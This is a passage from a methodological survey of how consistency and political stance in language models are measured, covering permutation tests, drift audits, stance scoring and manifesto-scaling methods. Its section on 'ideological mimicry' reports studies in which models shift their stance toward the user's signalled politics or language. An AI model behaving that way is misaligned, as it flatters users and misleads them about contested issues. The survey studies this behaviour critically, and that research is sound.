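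Most of the paper's comparisons involve more than two distributions, so it calculates the centroid, which is the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all the others, and uses that average divergence as the score. A score of zero means that all the answer distributions are the same. The paper gives the highest possible score as about 0.46 with two options and 0.56 with three, but the printed formula doesn't produce these numbers. For a model that switches completely from yes to no, it gives 0.31 bits. Using natural logarithms and taking the square root gives both stated limits, so the published scores are probably on that scale. Our 80% and 60% example would score about 0.08 on the same scale.

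The models were Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Cohere's Command R, 01.AI's Yi, a Japanese model from Stability AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all now old. For comparison, 84 people each answered several questions on one topic, and another 81 answered paraphrases. These participants saw only controversial American topics in English. The table shows inconsistency within those topics.

| Respondent | Average | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
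|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned for chat | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Moore and colleagues conclude that the large models were about as consistent as people or more so. However, people could only answer yes or no, while a model could shift its probability for an answer from 60% to 55%. A nearly undecided person who changed sides was therefore scored as having completely reversed. The paper acknowledges this and reports that the gap between people and models narrows under a measure that uses only each model's top answer.

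Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent within uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. A tendency to say yes could explain part of the difference. Among the American questions, yes was the supportive answer to 94% of those on uncontroversial topics but only 65% of those on controversial ones. A model that always said yes would be perfectly consistent on women's rights, where yes expresses the same stance on every question. On euthanasia, its answers would split three to two, because two of the five questions are about whether legalisation could lead to abuse. Yes-saying can't be the whole explanation, since models were also consistent on income inequality, where a consistent respondent has to say no to some questions. Part of the measured inconsistency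 on euthanasia may also reflect a reasonable opinion, since someone can support legalisation and still think it could lead to abuse.

Base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions, were generally more consistent than the chat models made from them. (For paraphrases, a caption in the paper names Llama 3 as an exception, but a sentence in the text has it the other way round.) The narrow range could again be the cause. A model that moves from 55% yes to 45% yes has changed its preferred answer, but the divergence is only 0.007 bits, compared with 0.71 bits for a move from 95% to 5%. If base models spread their probability more evenly, they will look consistent simply because they don't give any answer a high probability.

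Except for Llama 2, the models were somewhat less consistent when they wrote arguments than when they chose an option. Llama 3 classified the stance of these arguments, and its labels agreed substantially with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. All the models were most consistent in English, including Yi, which comes from a Chinese company. The tests in other languages used weaker paraphrases, though. Fluent speakers judged that all the wordings in a set asked the same thing only 69% of the time. The paper describes this as significantly better than chance, but a paraphrase test needs a much higher rate.

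*Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), quotes Moore as saying that the models are "actually incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics". This goes further than the paper, which found them less consistent on such topics but still comparable to people. Later projects have built different tests instead of repeating this one on newer models, so they don't show whether the 2024 results still hold. *VAL-Bench* (2025) uses 115,000 pairs of prompts that frame a controversy from Wikipedia in opposing ways, and *VALCON* (2026) checks whether a model applies the same value when its role changes.

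### Comparing sets of free-text answers

Free text has far too many possible answers for a tester to estimate the probability of each. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, avoid this by comparing how similar the answers are to one another. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, works as follows:

1. The model answers the original prompt k times and the changed prompt k times.
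2. A program calculates the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt, and of every pair that has one answer from each prompt. With ten answers each, that makes 45 similarities of the first kind and 100 of the second.
3. The program calculates the distance between these two collections of similarities. This number is the effect size. Rauba and colleagues use the cosine similarity of embeddings in step 2 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence here.
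4. The program pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of k, and repeats steps 2 and 3 on the new groups. It does this B times.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of random splits with an effect at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

The last two steps are a permutation test. If changing the prompt made no difference, the split of answers by prompt should look like a random split. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of random splits separate the answers at least as well as the split by prompt does.

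The program has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because similarities that share an answer aren't independent. This dependence was also a problem in FiSCo's test. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), the first version of the method, assumed that the similarities could be shuffled. The 2025 version corrects this.

### A worked example

We can see how the test works more easily with the energy distance, which several related methods use. It is twice the average distance between answers to different prompts, minus the average distance within each set of answers:

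energy distance = 2 × across − within the first − within the second.

Suppose a model answers the question about rent caps three times and the paraphrase three times. The average distance between an answer to the question and an answer to the paraphrase is 0.15. The answers to the question are 0.10 apart on average, and the answers to the paraphrase are 0.12 apart. The energy distance is 2 × 0.15 − 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.08. A tester who didn't subtract the distances within each set might have reported 0.15, most of which is ordinary variation.

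The p-value is the fraction of all possible splits of the six answers into two groups of three that give an energy distance of at least 0.08. There are 20 such splits, because there are 20 ways to choose which three answers go in the first group. Swapping the two groups doesn't change the energy distance, so the real split and its mirror image both score 0.08, and the p-value can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.1. Even if one prompt got three identical yeses and the other got three identical noes, the result would not be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

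| Answers per prompt | Possible splits | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

The effect size that Rauba and colleagues use isn't symmetric, since it includes the variation among answers to the original prompt but not among answers to the changed one. This is awkward for paraphrases, because neither wording is really the original, and swapping them can change the result. With three answers to each prompt, the lowest p-value this effect size can give is 1/20 = 0.05, which still isn't below the threshold.

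A test with enough answers to reach a low p-value can still often miss a real change. In the rent example, the true share of yeses is 60% for the question and 30% for the paraphrase. With ten answers to each, the tester would typically get six yeses for the question and three for the paraphrase. A permutation test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.37, so the tester would miss a large change. With 40 answers to each, 24 yeses against 12 would give a p-value of about 0.01.

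With very large samples, by contrast, even small differences can become statistically significant. If the share of yeses is 50% for one wording and 52% for another, 100 answers to each will almost never reveal the difference, but 10,000 often will. Almost any rewording has some effect on a model's probabilities, so a tester who collects enough answers can make nearly every paraphrase fail. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes testing only whether the two distributions differ by more than semantically irrelevant changes to the prompt would explain, not whether they are identical. A tester could apply this to the question about rent caps by first measuring the effect of typos and reordered clauses, then checking whether the paraphrase has a larger effect.

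### How much depends on the distance

Rauba and colleagues tried their method on a medical question, adding instructions such as "act as a doctor" or "act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles not to change the answers and four other roles (a comedian, a robot from the future, a reviewer for an AI conference and a child) to change them. With GPT-4, none of the medical roles produced a significant change, but only two of the other roles did. With GPT-3.5, three of the other roles did.

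GPT-4's effect size was 0.22 for the doctor, which wasn't significant, and 0.32 for the comedian, which was. An effect of about 0.2 evidently appears even without a detectable change, because small samples from one distribution never match exactly. A tester should publish the average effect from the random splits next to the effect measured in the actual comparison, so that readers can subtract it.

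In an appendix, the paper repeats the test with other distances, and the number of significant changes depends on which distance is used. The test showed significant changes for two of the eight roles with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, three with the Wasserstein distance, and all eight, including the doctor, with every version of the energy distance. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the distances mostly agree about which effects are significant. Changing the embedding model had a similarly large effect, with three significant changes for one model and eight for each of the other three.

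The sizes of the changes are more informative here than whether a change was detected. One energy distance detected a change for both the doctor and child roles, and the change was much larger for the child (0.14) than for the doctor (0.01). But the robot also scored only 0.01, so this distance didn't separate all the roles as expected either.

A tester can choose between distances by trying them on changes whose effect is already known. Rauba and colleagues did something similar to compare models. They wrote prompts about patients at risk of heart disease, then changed either a detail that shouldn't affect the advice, such as the patient's name, or one that should, such as a cholesterol level. Phi-3 came first when they allowed 1% false alarms, and Mistral-7B when they allowed 5%. Repeating the test with different distances would show which one detects the changes that matter without also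 flagging a change of name.

### Watching for ideological drift

The same kind of test can compare a model with its own past behaviour. A company could change the political slant of its chatbot by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a user's message. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) describe a way to audit for such changes from outside. They adapted a test that Levin and others designed to detect whether somebody had copied a system prompt.

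The auditor asks the chatbot a fixed set of general questions several times each, and repeats this later. A program averages the embeddings of the answers for each date and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two dates, within each question, so that both groups keep the same mix of subjects. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two averages are no more similar than they were before shuffling.

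To test this, Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five questions for each experiment, such as whether religious traditions should influence national laws. They compared answers under a neutral system prompt with answers under one that gave the model a religious outlook or a belief in a conspiracy theory. In the conspiracy experiment, they told the model to keep its beliefs implicit, and none of the questions mentioned the theory. A final experiment used the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4, with and without additions favouring conservative Christian values. To check for false alarms, they also compared answers generated under the same prompt.

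| Change | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o-mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o-mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
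| Christian conservative values | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The experiments together produced five false alarms in 196 comparisons, or 2.6%, which is within the 5% that the threshold allows. All 37 detections in the Grok result concern a single edited prompt, so they are weaker evidence than 37 detections across different prompts would be.

The larger problem is that these experiments tested only ideological changes. They don't show whether the audit would also flag a neutral change, such as a company asking its chatbot to write shorter sentences. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that it may flag differences that don't matter, and cite Levin's finding that even typos in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. An experiment with neutral edits would show how often this happens. Until then, when the audit flags a change, the only way to tell whether the slant has changed is to read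 the answers or have a judge model classify their positions.

Comparing averages also misses some changes. Suppose that a chatbot used to write neutral essays about rent caps, and now argues for them half the time and against them half the time. If we place the neutral essays at 0 on a line and the others at −1 and 1, the average is 0 before and after. The energy distance with ordinary distances detects this change. The average distance is 1 between an old essay and a new one, 0 between two old essays, and 1 between two new ones, so the energy distance is 2 × 1 − 0 − 1 = 1.

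But this advantage disappears if the tester calculates the energy distance from cosine distances, as the code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) does by default. When each embedding is scaled to length 1, the result is just the squared distance between the two average embeddings. A tester who wants to detect a split in opinion should use the straight-line distance between embeddings instead.

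Averaging over all the questions can also hide changes, since a shift on one question can cancel an opposite shift on another. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by calculating an energy distance for each prompt and adding the results. When a service reports probabilities, a cheaper method makes frequent checks affordable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token of output many times and runs a permutation test on the average log-probabilities of the possible tokens. However, the first token of a reply reveals little about its politics unless the question forces a choice between options.

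### Removing the randomness

A tester can avoid random sampling, as Faghih and Hua and their co-authors did, by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. If the service does return the same reply to the same prompt each time, one run per prompt is enough, and any difference between the replies to two prompts comes from the prompts.

In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) compute a consistency score using greedy decoding. The model answers k paraphrases of a prompt, and the score is the share of replies that match the most common one. If six of ten paraphrases get the same reply, the score is 0.6. The score can't fall below 1/k, so a model that gives ten different replies to ten paraphrases still scores 0.1.

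They applied the score to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, before and after compressing it with their company's method. Their headline result is that removing 32% of the parameters raised the average score from 23.8% to 55.9%. This is hard to reconcile with a second set of results, from 50 prompts each, in which compression raised the score only from 0.296 to 0.316 on arithmetic and lowered it from 0.440 to 0.232 on facts. The paper's best contribution is an example of why its score needs an accuracy check. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave various answers, including Jupiter, and scored 0.2. The compressed model answered "the sun" six times out of ten and scored 0.6.

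The cost of greedy decoding is that it hides how close the alternatives were. Suppose that a model answers with a single word, yes or no:

| Yes to the first wording | Yes to the second wording | Greedy answers | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | Yes, then no | 0.02 |
| 95% | 55% | Yes both times | 0.40 |

The greedy test reports an inconsistency when almost nothing changed and misses the large change. With longer replies, the greedy answer may not reflect the model's usual position. If 40% of replies begin with "Yes", 30% with "No" and 30% with "Cities should not", greedy decoding produces a yes, although the model opposes rent caps 60% of the time. Greedy decoding is suitable for checking whether a fixed system gives the same reply to two wordings. If a service samples its replies, the tester has to sample as well to find out what users will experience.

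### Many tests at once

A tester who runs many tests at a threshold of 0.05 should expect some false alarms. Rauba and colleagues report 72 tests, one for each combination of eight roles and nine models. About 3.6 of them should be significant by chance, and 18 were. Most of the 18 are therefore probably real, but we can't tell which.

The simplest correction for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Rauba and colleagues recommend it, but the significance stars in their results table use the uncorrected thresholds. With 72 tests, the corrected threshold is 0.05/72, or about 0.0007. At most two of the 18 results can meet it, both for the comedian. To produce a p-value that low, a symmetric test would also need at least seven answers per prompt and at least 1,439 random splits.

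Testing a model repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests a chatbot every week at a threshold of 0.05 and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* combines p-values from repeated tests using e-values, which measure evidence of a change. When nothing has changed, an e-value averages at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%. Evidence can accumulate over several weeks, so a small but lasting change can eventually be detected.

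### The average and the worst pair

A tester with several wordings also has to decide how to summarise the distances between them, because two models can have the same average distance but behave differently. Six wordings make 15 pairs. Suppose one model gives the same distribution of answers for five of the wordings, and the sixth differs from each of them by 0.60. Ten pairs are at distance zero and five at 0.60, so the average is 0.20. Another model treats three wordings one way and three another, with a distance of 0.33 between the groups. Nine pairs are at 0.33 and six at zero, so the average is again about 0.20. The first model is more worrying if somebody can exploit the sixth wording, and the tester can see this only by comparing the largest distances, which are 0.60 and 0.33.

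The worst pair is also the most sensitive to chance. If a model is equally likely to say yes or no whatever the wording, the true distances are all zero. But if a tester collects ten answers to each of ten wordings, the largest of the 45 measured distances will be nearly 0.5 on average. Adding more wordings raises this maximum, so a tester can't compare the worst pair from a set of five wordings with the worst pair from a set of 20.

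A permutation test can check whether the largest distance between any two wordings is more than chance would produce. The tester shuffles the answers among all the wordings, records the largest distance, and repeats this many times. If the real maximum is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test needs no separate correction for the number of pairs. The real maximum is still inflated, because the tester picked that pair for being extreme. To estimate the true distance, the tester should collect fresh answers to those two wordings and measure again.

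## Measuring political similarity between answers

The methods described so far can show that a model's answers changed, but not whether they changed politically. Suppose that a tester has these four answers:

- for rent caps: "Yes, cities should cap rents."
- against rent caps: "No, cities should not cap rents."
- for a minimum wage: "Yes, governments should set a minimum wage."
- against a minimum wage: "No, governments should not set a minimum wage."

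On a simple economic scale, both answers in favour score −1 (left-wing) and both answers against score 1 (right-wing). The table compares the gap between two answers' scores with the share of words they have in common.

| Pair | Shared words divided by total words | Political distance |
|---|---|---|
| For and against a minimum wage | 0.67 | 2 |
| For and against rent caps | 0.57 | 2 |
| Against both policies | 0.27 | 0 |
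| For both policies | 0.20 | 0 |
| For rent caps, against a minimum wage | 0.08 | 2 |
| Against rent caps, for a minimum wage | 0.08 | 2 |

The two pairs that share a subject have the most words in common, yet they are as far apart politically as the scale allows.

General embeddings probably have a similar problem. *PRISM* (2025) argues that existing embedding models give high similarity scores to texts with shared content, such as news reports of the same event, and capture their ideological differences poorly. This fits the earlier results on negated and contradictory sentences, although those were about facts, not politics.

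Some researchers train embeddings to represent stance. *TATA* (2023) moves the embeddings of texts with the same stance closer together, much as Hoche and his co-authors did with correct answers. It combines topic-agnostic embeddings, which represent stance regardless of the subject, with topic-aware ones, because a text can support one thing and be neutral on another. The combination gave the best results at the time on the stance benchmark VAST, including on topics with no training examples.

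Even a perfect stance embedding would miss some political differences between answers. "Yes, governments should cut business taxes" and "Yes, cities should cap rents" are both answers in favour, but they usually come from opposite political sides. *PRISM* therefore builds its embeddings from political topics and scores the bias of a text on each one, so a tester can see which topics separate two answers. Models trained on political material may still work poorly on new texts. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that fine-tuned encoders, the usual tool for classifying ideology, performed poorly on its documents.

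### Making a stance score

The alternative is to score each answer's stance. A person or a judge model classifies the answer as for, against or neutral, or rates it on a scale. The tester then decides which political side that stance belongs to, averages the scores on each axis, and uses the difference between two averages as the distance.

Averaging over issues can hide disagreement. Suppose one model supports rent caps and opposes a minimum wage, while another does the reverse. Both average zero on the economic scale, so the distance between them is zero, although they disagree on both issues. Measuring the distance on each issue and then averaging gives 2. Averaging the issues first never makes models look less similar than comparing them issue by issue, because the distance between two averages is never larger than the average distance.

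Language models can combine left-wing and right-wing positions. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) found that larger models agreed most with left-wing parties overall. These models favoured environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, which is usually a right-wing cause. They had no consistent position on migration.

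A tester also has to correct for a model's tendency to agree with statements, which complicated the results of Moore and colleagues. Suppose a questionnaire has six statements that favour rent regulation and two that oppose it. A model that agrees with everything gives six answers in favour and two against, so its average is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.50. The tester can instead take the share of favourable statements the model agrees with and subtract the share of unfavourable ones, which gives 6/6 − 2/2 = 0. Ceron and colleagues use a similar correction, although their printed formula leaves it unclear which disagreements count. They also simulated a model that always agrees. It matched left-wing and centre parties more often than right-wing ones, because the left-wing and centre parties had agreed with more of the statements.

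A distance based on several axes depends on how much each axis counts. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has 62 propositions and places people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. Its scoring formula is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic axis and 43 affect the social one. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition and 0.47 for a social one. The remaining proposition, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, affects neither axis, so two respondents can disagree about it completely and still be at distance zero.

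Their figures also give the variance of scores from random answers, which is 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social one. Two sets of random answers will therefore typically be about √(2 × (3.91 + 1.54)) = 3.3 points apart, and most of that distance comes from the economic axis.

### Refusals and balanced answers

A model can score zero on rent caps because it refuses to answer, sets out both sides, backs a compromise, or supports caps half the time and opposes them the other half. Suppose a tester scores support as 1, opposition as −1 and a refusal as 0, and compares the average answers to the question and its paraphrase:

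| Model | Answers to the question | Answers to the paraphrase | Distance, refusals as 0 | Distance, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 10% support, 90% refuse | 10% oppose, 90% refuse | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Direct | 70% support, 30% oppose | 50% support, 50% oppose | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Whenever the evasive model takes a position, the rewording completely reverses that position. But scoring refusals as 0 gives the model averages of 0.10 on the question and −0.10 on the paraphrase, so it looks moderate and twice as consistent as the direct model.

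Making refusals a separate category doesn't change the ranking. The total variation distance is 0.10 for the evasive model and 0.20 for the direct one. The ranking isn't wrong, since the evasive model gives the same kind of reply 90% of the time, but the tester also needs to report how often each model refuses and what position it takes when it doesn't refuse. With a refusal rate of 90%, collecting 20 answers that take a position requires about 200 runs.

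Leaving out refusals causes a different problem if a model refuses some users more than others. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models short user biographies before asking political questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced a usable rating for only 59% of these prompts, and it failed more often when the biography suggested a conservative user. The researchers left Gemini out of that analysis and checked that their main result for the other models still held when comparing only questions answered for users of every ideology.

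Sometimes a model is missing from the results entirely because it refused to answer. Hanna and Hanna (2026), in *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs*, required a bare number for each proposition of the Political Compass Test. Anthropic's Claude refused, so their comparison covers only systems that took the test.

A balanced answer gives the user useful content, which a refusal does not. It also takes no definite position, so it differs from a compromise such as capping rents for five years. All three may be rated 3 on a five-point scale, so it's safer to have the judge record the type of reply before rating its stance. A different test, for equal treatment, is needed to check whether a model gives balanced answers to one side's requests and committed answers to the other's.

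### Scaling political texts

Political scientists had to place party manifestos on a scale long before anyone wanted to do it with chatbots. Wordscores, a method from 2003, starts from reference texts with known positions and scores new texts by how similar their word frequencies are. Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch introduced in 2008, works without reference texts. It assumes that the number of times word j appears in text i follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with mean

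exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ).

Here αᵢ allows for the length of the text and ψⱼ for how common the word is. The text's position is θᵢ, and βⱼ measures how strongly the word's use depends on position. A program finds the values that best fit all the word counts. For example, if β is −0.5 for "tenants", a text at −1 will use the word about 2.7 times as often as an equally long text at 1. The distance between two texts is the difference between their θ values.

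The formula doesn't tie θ to politics, so if the texts differ mainly in subject, Wordfish will probably place them by subject. Given many longer versions of the four answers above, it could well put the housing answers at one end and the wage answers at the other. Wordfish therefore suits manifestos, which cover much the same subjects, better than a mixed collection of chatbot answers.

*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) traces the development from these methods to language models that label texts as a human coder would. It follows Le Mens and Gallego's "ask and average" approach, in which a model answers many narrow questions about small pieces of text and a program averages the answers. The paper uses a panel of models to apply this approach, sentence by sentence, to environmental positions in the 2024 European elections. No single technique has become standard. *Making Political Text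 Scaling Comparable* (2026) covers 17 algorithms and how sensitive they are to their settings.

Neutral sentences cause the same problem as refusals. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (Golub and Padó, 2026) describes RILE, a standard left-right scale for manifestos that mainly reflects economic policy. RILE subtracts the share of sentences with left-wing positions from the share with right-wing ones. An essay with five left-wing sentences and five neutral ones scores −0.50, but with 40 more neutral sentences of background it scores −0.10. A model that pads its answers will therefore seem more moderate than one that expresses the same positions with less background.

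Errors on individual sentences can cancel out over a long text, unless they all lean the same way. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (2025) reports that three fine-tuned models had difficulty with neutral and right-wing sentences but followed expert ratings closely for whole manifestos. A chatbot's answer may have only five sentences, so a tester shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

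Judges may also find it easier to compare two texts than to rate each one. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) used comparisons to place US federal agencies on a scale. Three language models said which of two agencies people perceive as more liberal, and the researchers turned the verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model:

log(Pr(i beats j) / Pr(j beats i)) = λᵢ − λⱼ.

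If judges pick one answer as more liberal than another 80% of the time, the two answers' scores differ by log 4, or about 1.39. If they also pick the second over a third 80% of the time, they should pick the first over the third 94% of the time, and the tester can check this prediction. The method works badly for answers that are plainly opposed. If the judges always pick the same one and no chain of closer comparisons links the two, the estimated difference has no upper limit.

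### Whether a stance survives rewording

A stance score means little if rewording the statement would change it, so Ceron and colleagues require consistency across wordings before describing a model's politics at all. Their dataset, ProbVAA, contains 239 policy statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters with parties) in seven European countries. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement. Native speakers wrote one version that added "not" and another that reversed the meaning without a negation.

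Each model received every version of a statement with six different instructions and with the answer options in both orders. It gave 30 responses to each prompt, and a stance counted only if the responses clearly leaned one way (at least about 22 of 30). Ceron and colleagues then used only the statements on which a model had passed every test. This keeps them from mistaking noise for ideology, but the results describe a model's politics only on issues where its answers are stable.

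For comparison, six students answered several versions of 50 of the statements. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when answers tend to reverse. A consistent respondent should score 1 on paraphrases and well below 0 in the other columns.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
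| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but reversed its answers much less reliably. A model that agrees with everything would show an extreme form of this pattern.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the lowest possible kappa depends on how often a respondent agrees. A respondent who agrees with 80% of the statements and reverses every answer under negation gets a kappa of −0.47, not −1. The models, which are all old now, tended to agree. This may explain some of their difference from the students, but not all of it, because the two smallest models did no better than random answers on the negated and reversed statements.

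Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek, on 24 issues, most of them outside US politics. They asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then checked whether the stance changed when they added an opposing argument, added arguments from both sides, reformulated the question, or translated it. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 model-issue combinations (55%). Mistral-7B's stance changed on 19 issues and Grok-3-mini's on five.

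Alali and colleagues call this substantial consistency, but they don't estimate how often stances would change by chance. The models sampled their words at a fairly high temperature and gave one response per wording. Suppose a model takes one side 80% of the time, whatever the prompt. The majority of three responses will then be on that side about 90% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four new majorities differs from the original is about 42%. The study found changes in 45% of cases, so random variation could account for many of them. Random variation can't be equally common on every issue, however, because no model ever changed its stance on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the blockade of Qatar was justified.

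Some of the changes, even if real, wouldn't be inconsistencies. One reformulation replaced "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", and a model can answer yes to both without contradiction. Eight of the nine models changed at least once on this issue, possibly for that reason in some cases. An argument may also justify a change, although the arguments here were only about a sentence long.

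### How stable are Political Compass coordinates?

Hanna and Hanna gave a French version of the Political Compass Test to 11 systems, 20 times each. They report that the average position of most systems settled within five to ten runs. This is weak evidence of a stable ideology, because a running average settles eventually even for random answers. Their results for individual propositions are more convincing, since most systems varied little from run to run and ten propositions drew identical answers from all of them. But every run used the same prompt, so the study can't show whether different wording would have changed the answers.

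Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and option order. The larger models usually scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. Changing the language often moved a result by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a 20-point scale, which is modest but could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

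The order of the options can matter more. A model that always picks the first option, whatever the proposition, gets a social score of 4.36 under the standard order and looks markedly authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues reversed the options and their labels to cancel this kind of bias, which leaves such a model at the centre.

A position at the centre therefore isn't evidence of moderate views. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, landed near the centre even though it chose one of the two extreme options for 79% of the economic propositions. Its answers pointed left exactly as often as chance would predict, so they cancelled out. A tester can distinguish this from moderation by reporting, alongside the coordinates, the share of extreme answers and the share pointing in one direction.

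How a model is asked also affects the result. When Qwen 3 models reasoned before answering, their positions varied less but were also 0.33 points further left on average. Two sampling settings also differed, so the reasoning may not be the whole cause. Either way, a smaller spread doesn't mean the test has measured the same position more precisely.

### Change towards the user's politics

Some issues in Alali and colleagues' study involved two countries with different languages. Translating the question from one country's language to the other's reversed the models' stances in 36.7% of these cases. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. A model that tends to side with whoever is asking could tell each user what they already believe, which is a different problem from the unreliability of a model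 that changes sides at random.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues use the term *ideological mimicry* for change towards the politics signalled by a prompt. An ordinary distance can't distinguish mimicry from other change, because it has no sign to show the direction. In an invented example, a tester measures how much three models change their stance after the user reveals a political side, recording moves towards the user as positive and moves away as negative.

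| Issue | Follows the user | Changes arbitrarily | Opposes the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent caps | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Minimum wage | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Business taxes | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Union rights | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average signed change | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The average distance is the same for all three, and neither the Wasserstein distance nor any other metric would help. To get the signed change, the tester has to decide in advance which direction counts as towards the user, then subtract the old stance from the new one along that direction.

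Random changes also affect the average signed change less than the average distance, because they tend to cancel instead of adding up. But this can hide instability, as with the arbitrary model in the table, whose signed changes average zero. It therefore makes sense to report both averages.

Something like the opposing model occurs in practice. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) told models to adopt left-wing libertarian personas, and three of the four smallest models moved right on the economic axis instead of left. If measured only by distance, these shifts would have counted as successful steering.

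To look for mimicry, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some prompts differed only in terminology, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", some contained a political assumption, and some gave the user's biography. The researchers rated every answer on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant support for a side chosen beforehand.

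Opposing terminology moved the average stance by 0.74 points in the expected direction, and opposing assumptions moved it by 1.14. All ten models showed both effects. When a biography stated the user's ideology, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

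The terminology result is the more reliable of the first two. In the multiple-choice version of the test with assumptions, models rated different statements for each side, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side. A model that answers "agree" to everything would score 4 for one side and 2 for the other, which would look like mimicry. A thoughtful respondent could also agree both that immigration puts pressure on public services and that it helps the economy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore describe this result as a difference in agreement and not purely a change of position. The terminology test mostly avoids this problem because the question stays the same, although "illegal" and "undocumented" describe people differently.

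Changing the terminology also reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. These rates are less reliable than the averages. For written answers from the open-weight models, the rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge model scored them. In a check on 200 answers, the judges' combined rating fell on the same side as the human rating in only 80.5% of cases, so some apparent reversals may be scoring errors. The direction of the effect was the same for every judge.

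Wording that favoured the chosen side moved the stance by 0.74 points from the answers to neutral survey questions, while wording against it moved the stance by only 0.23. The models may be less affected by prompts that go against their usual leaning. Or the survey questions may not have been exactly halfway between the two wordings, in which case we can learn little about the models from the asymmetry.

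### Using political axes in other countries

Many political scales come from the politics of one country. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) places 43 models on a scale together with US political actors, based on their responses to bills, court cases and survey questions. Such scales usually place politicians who often vote together close to each other. This works for US politics because the votes show which positions the same politicians tend to hold. But it gives no way to place an answer about Kashmir or the Aegean islands, disputes that have no obvious left or right side.

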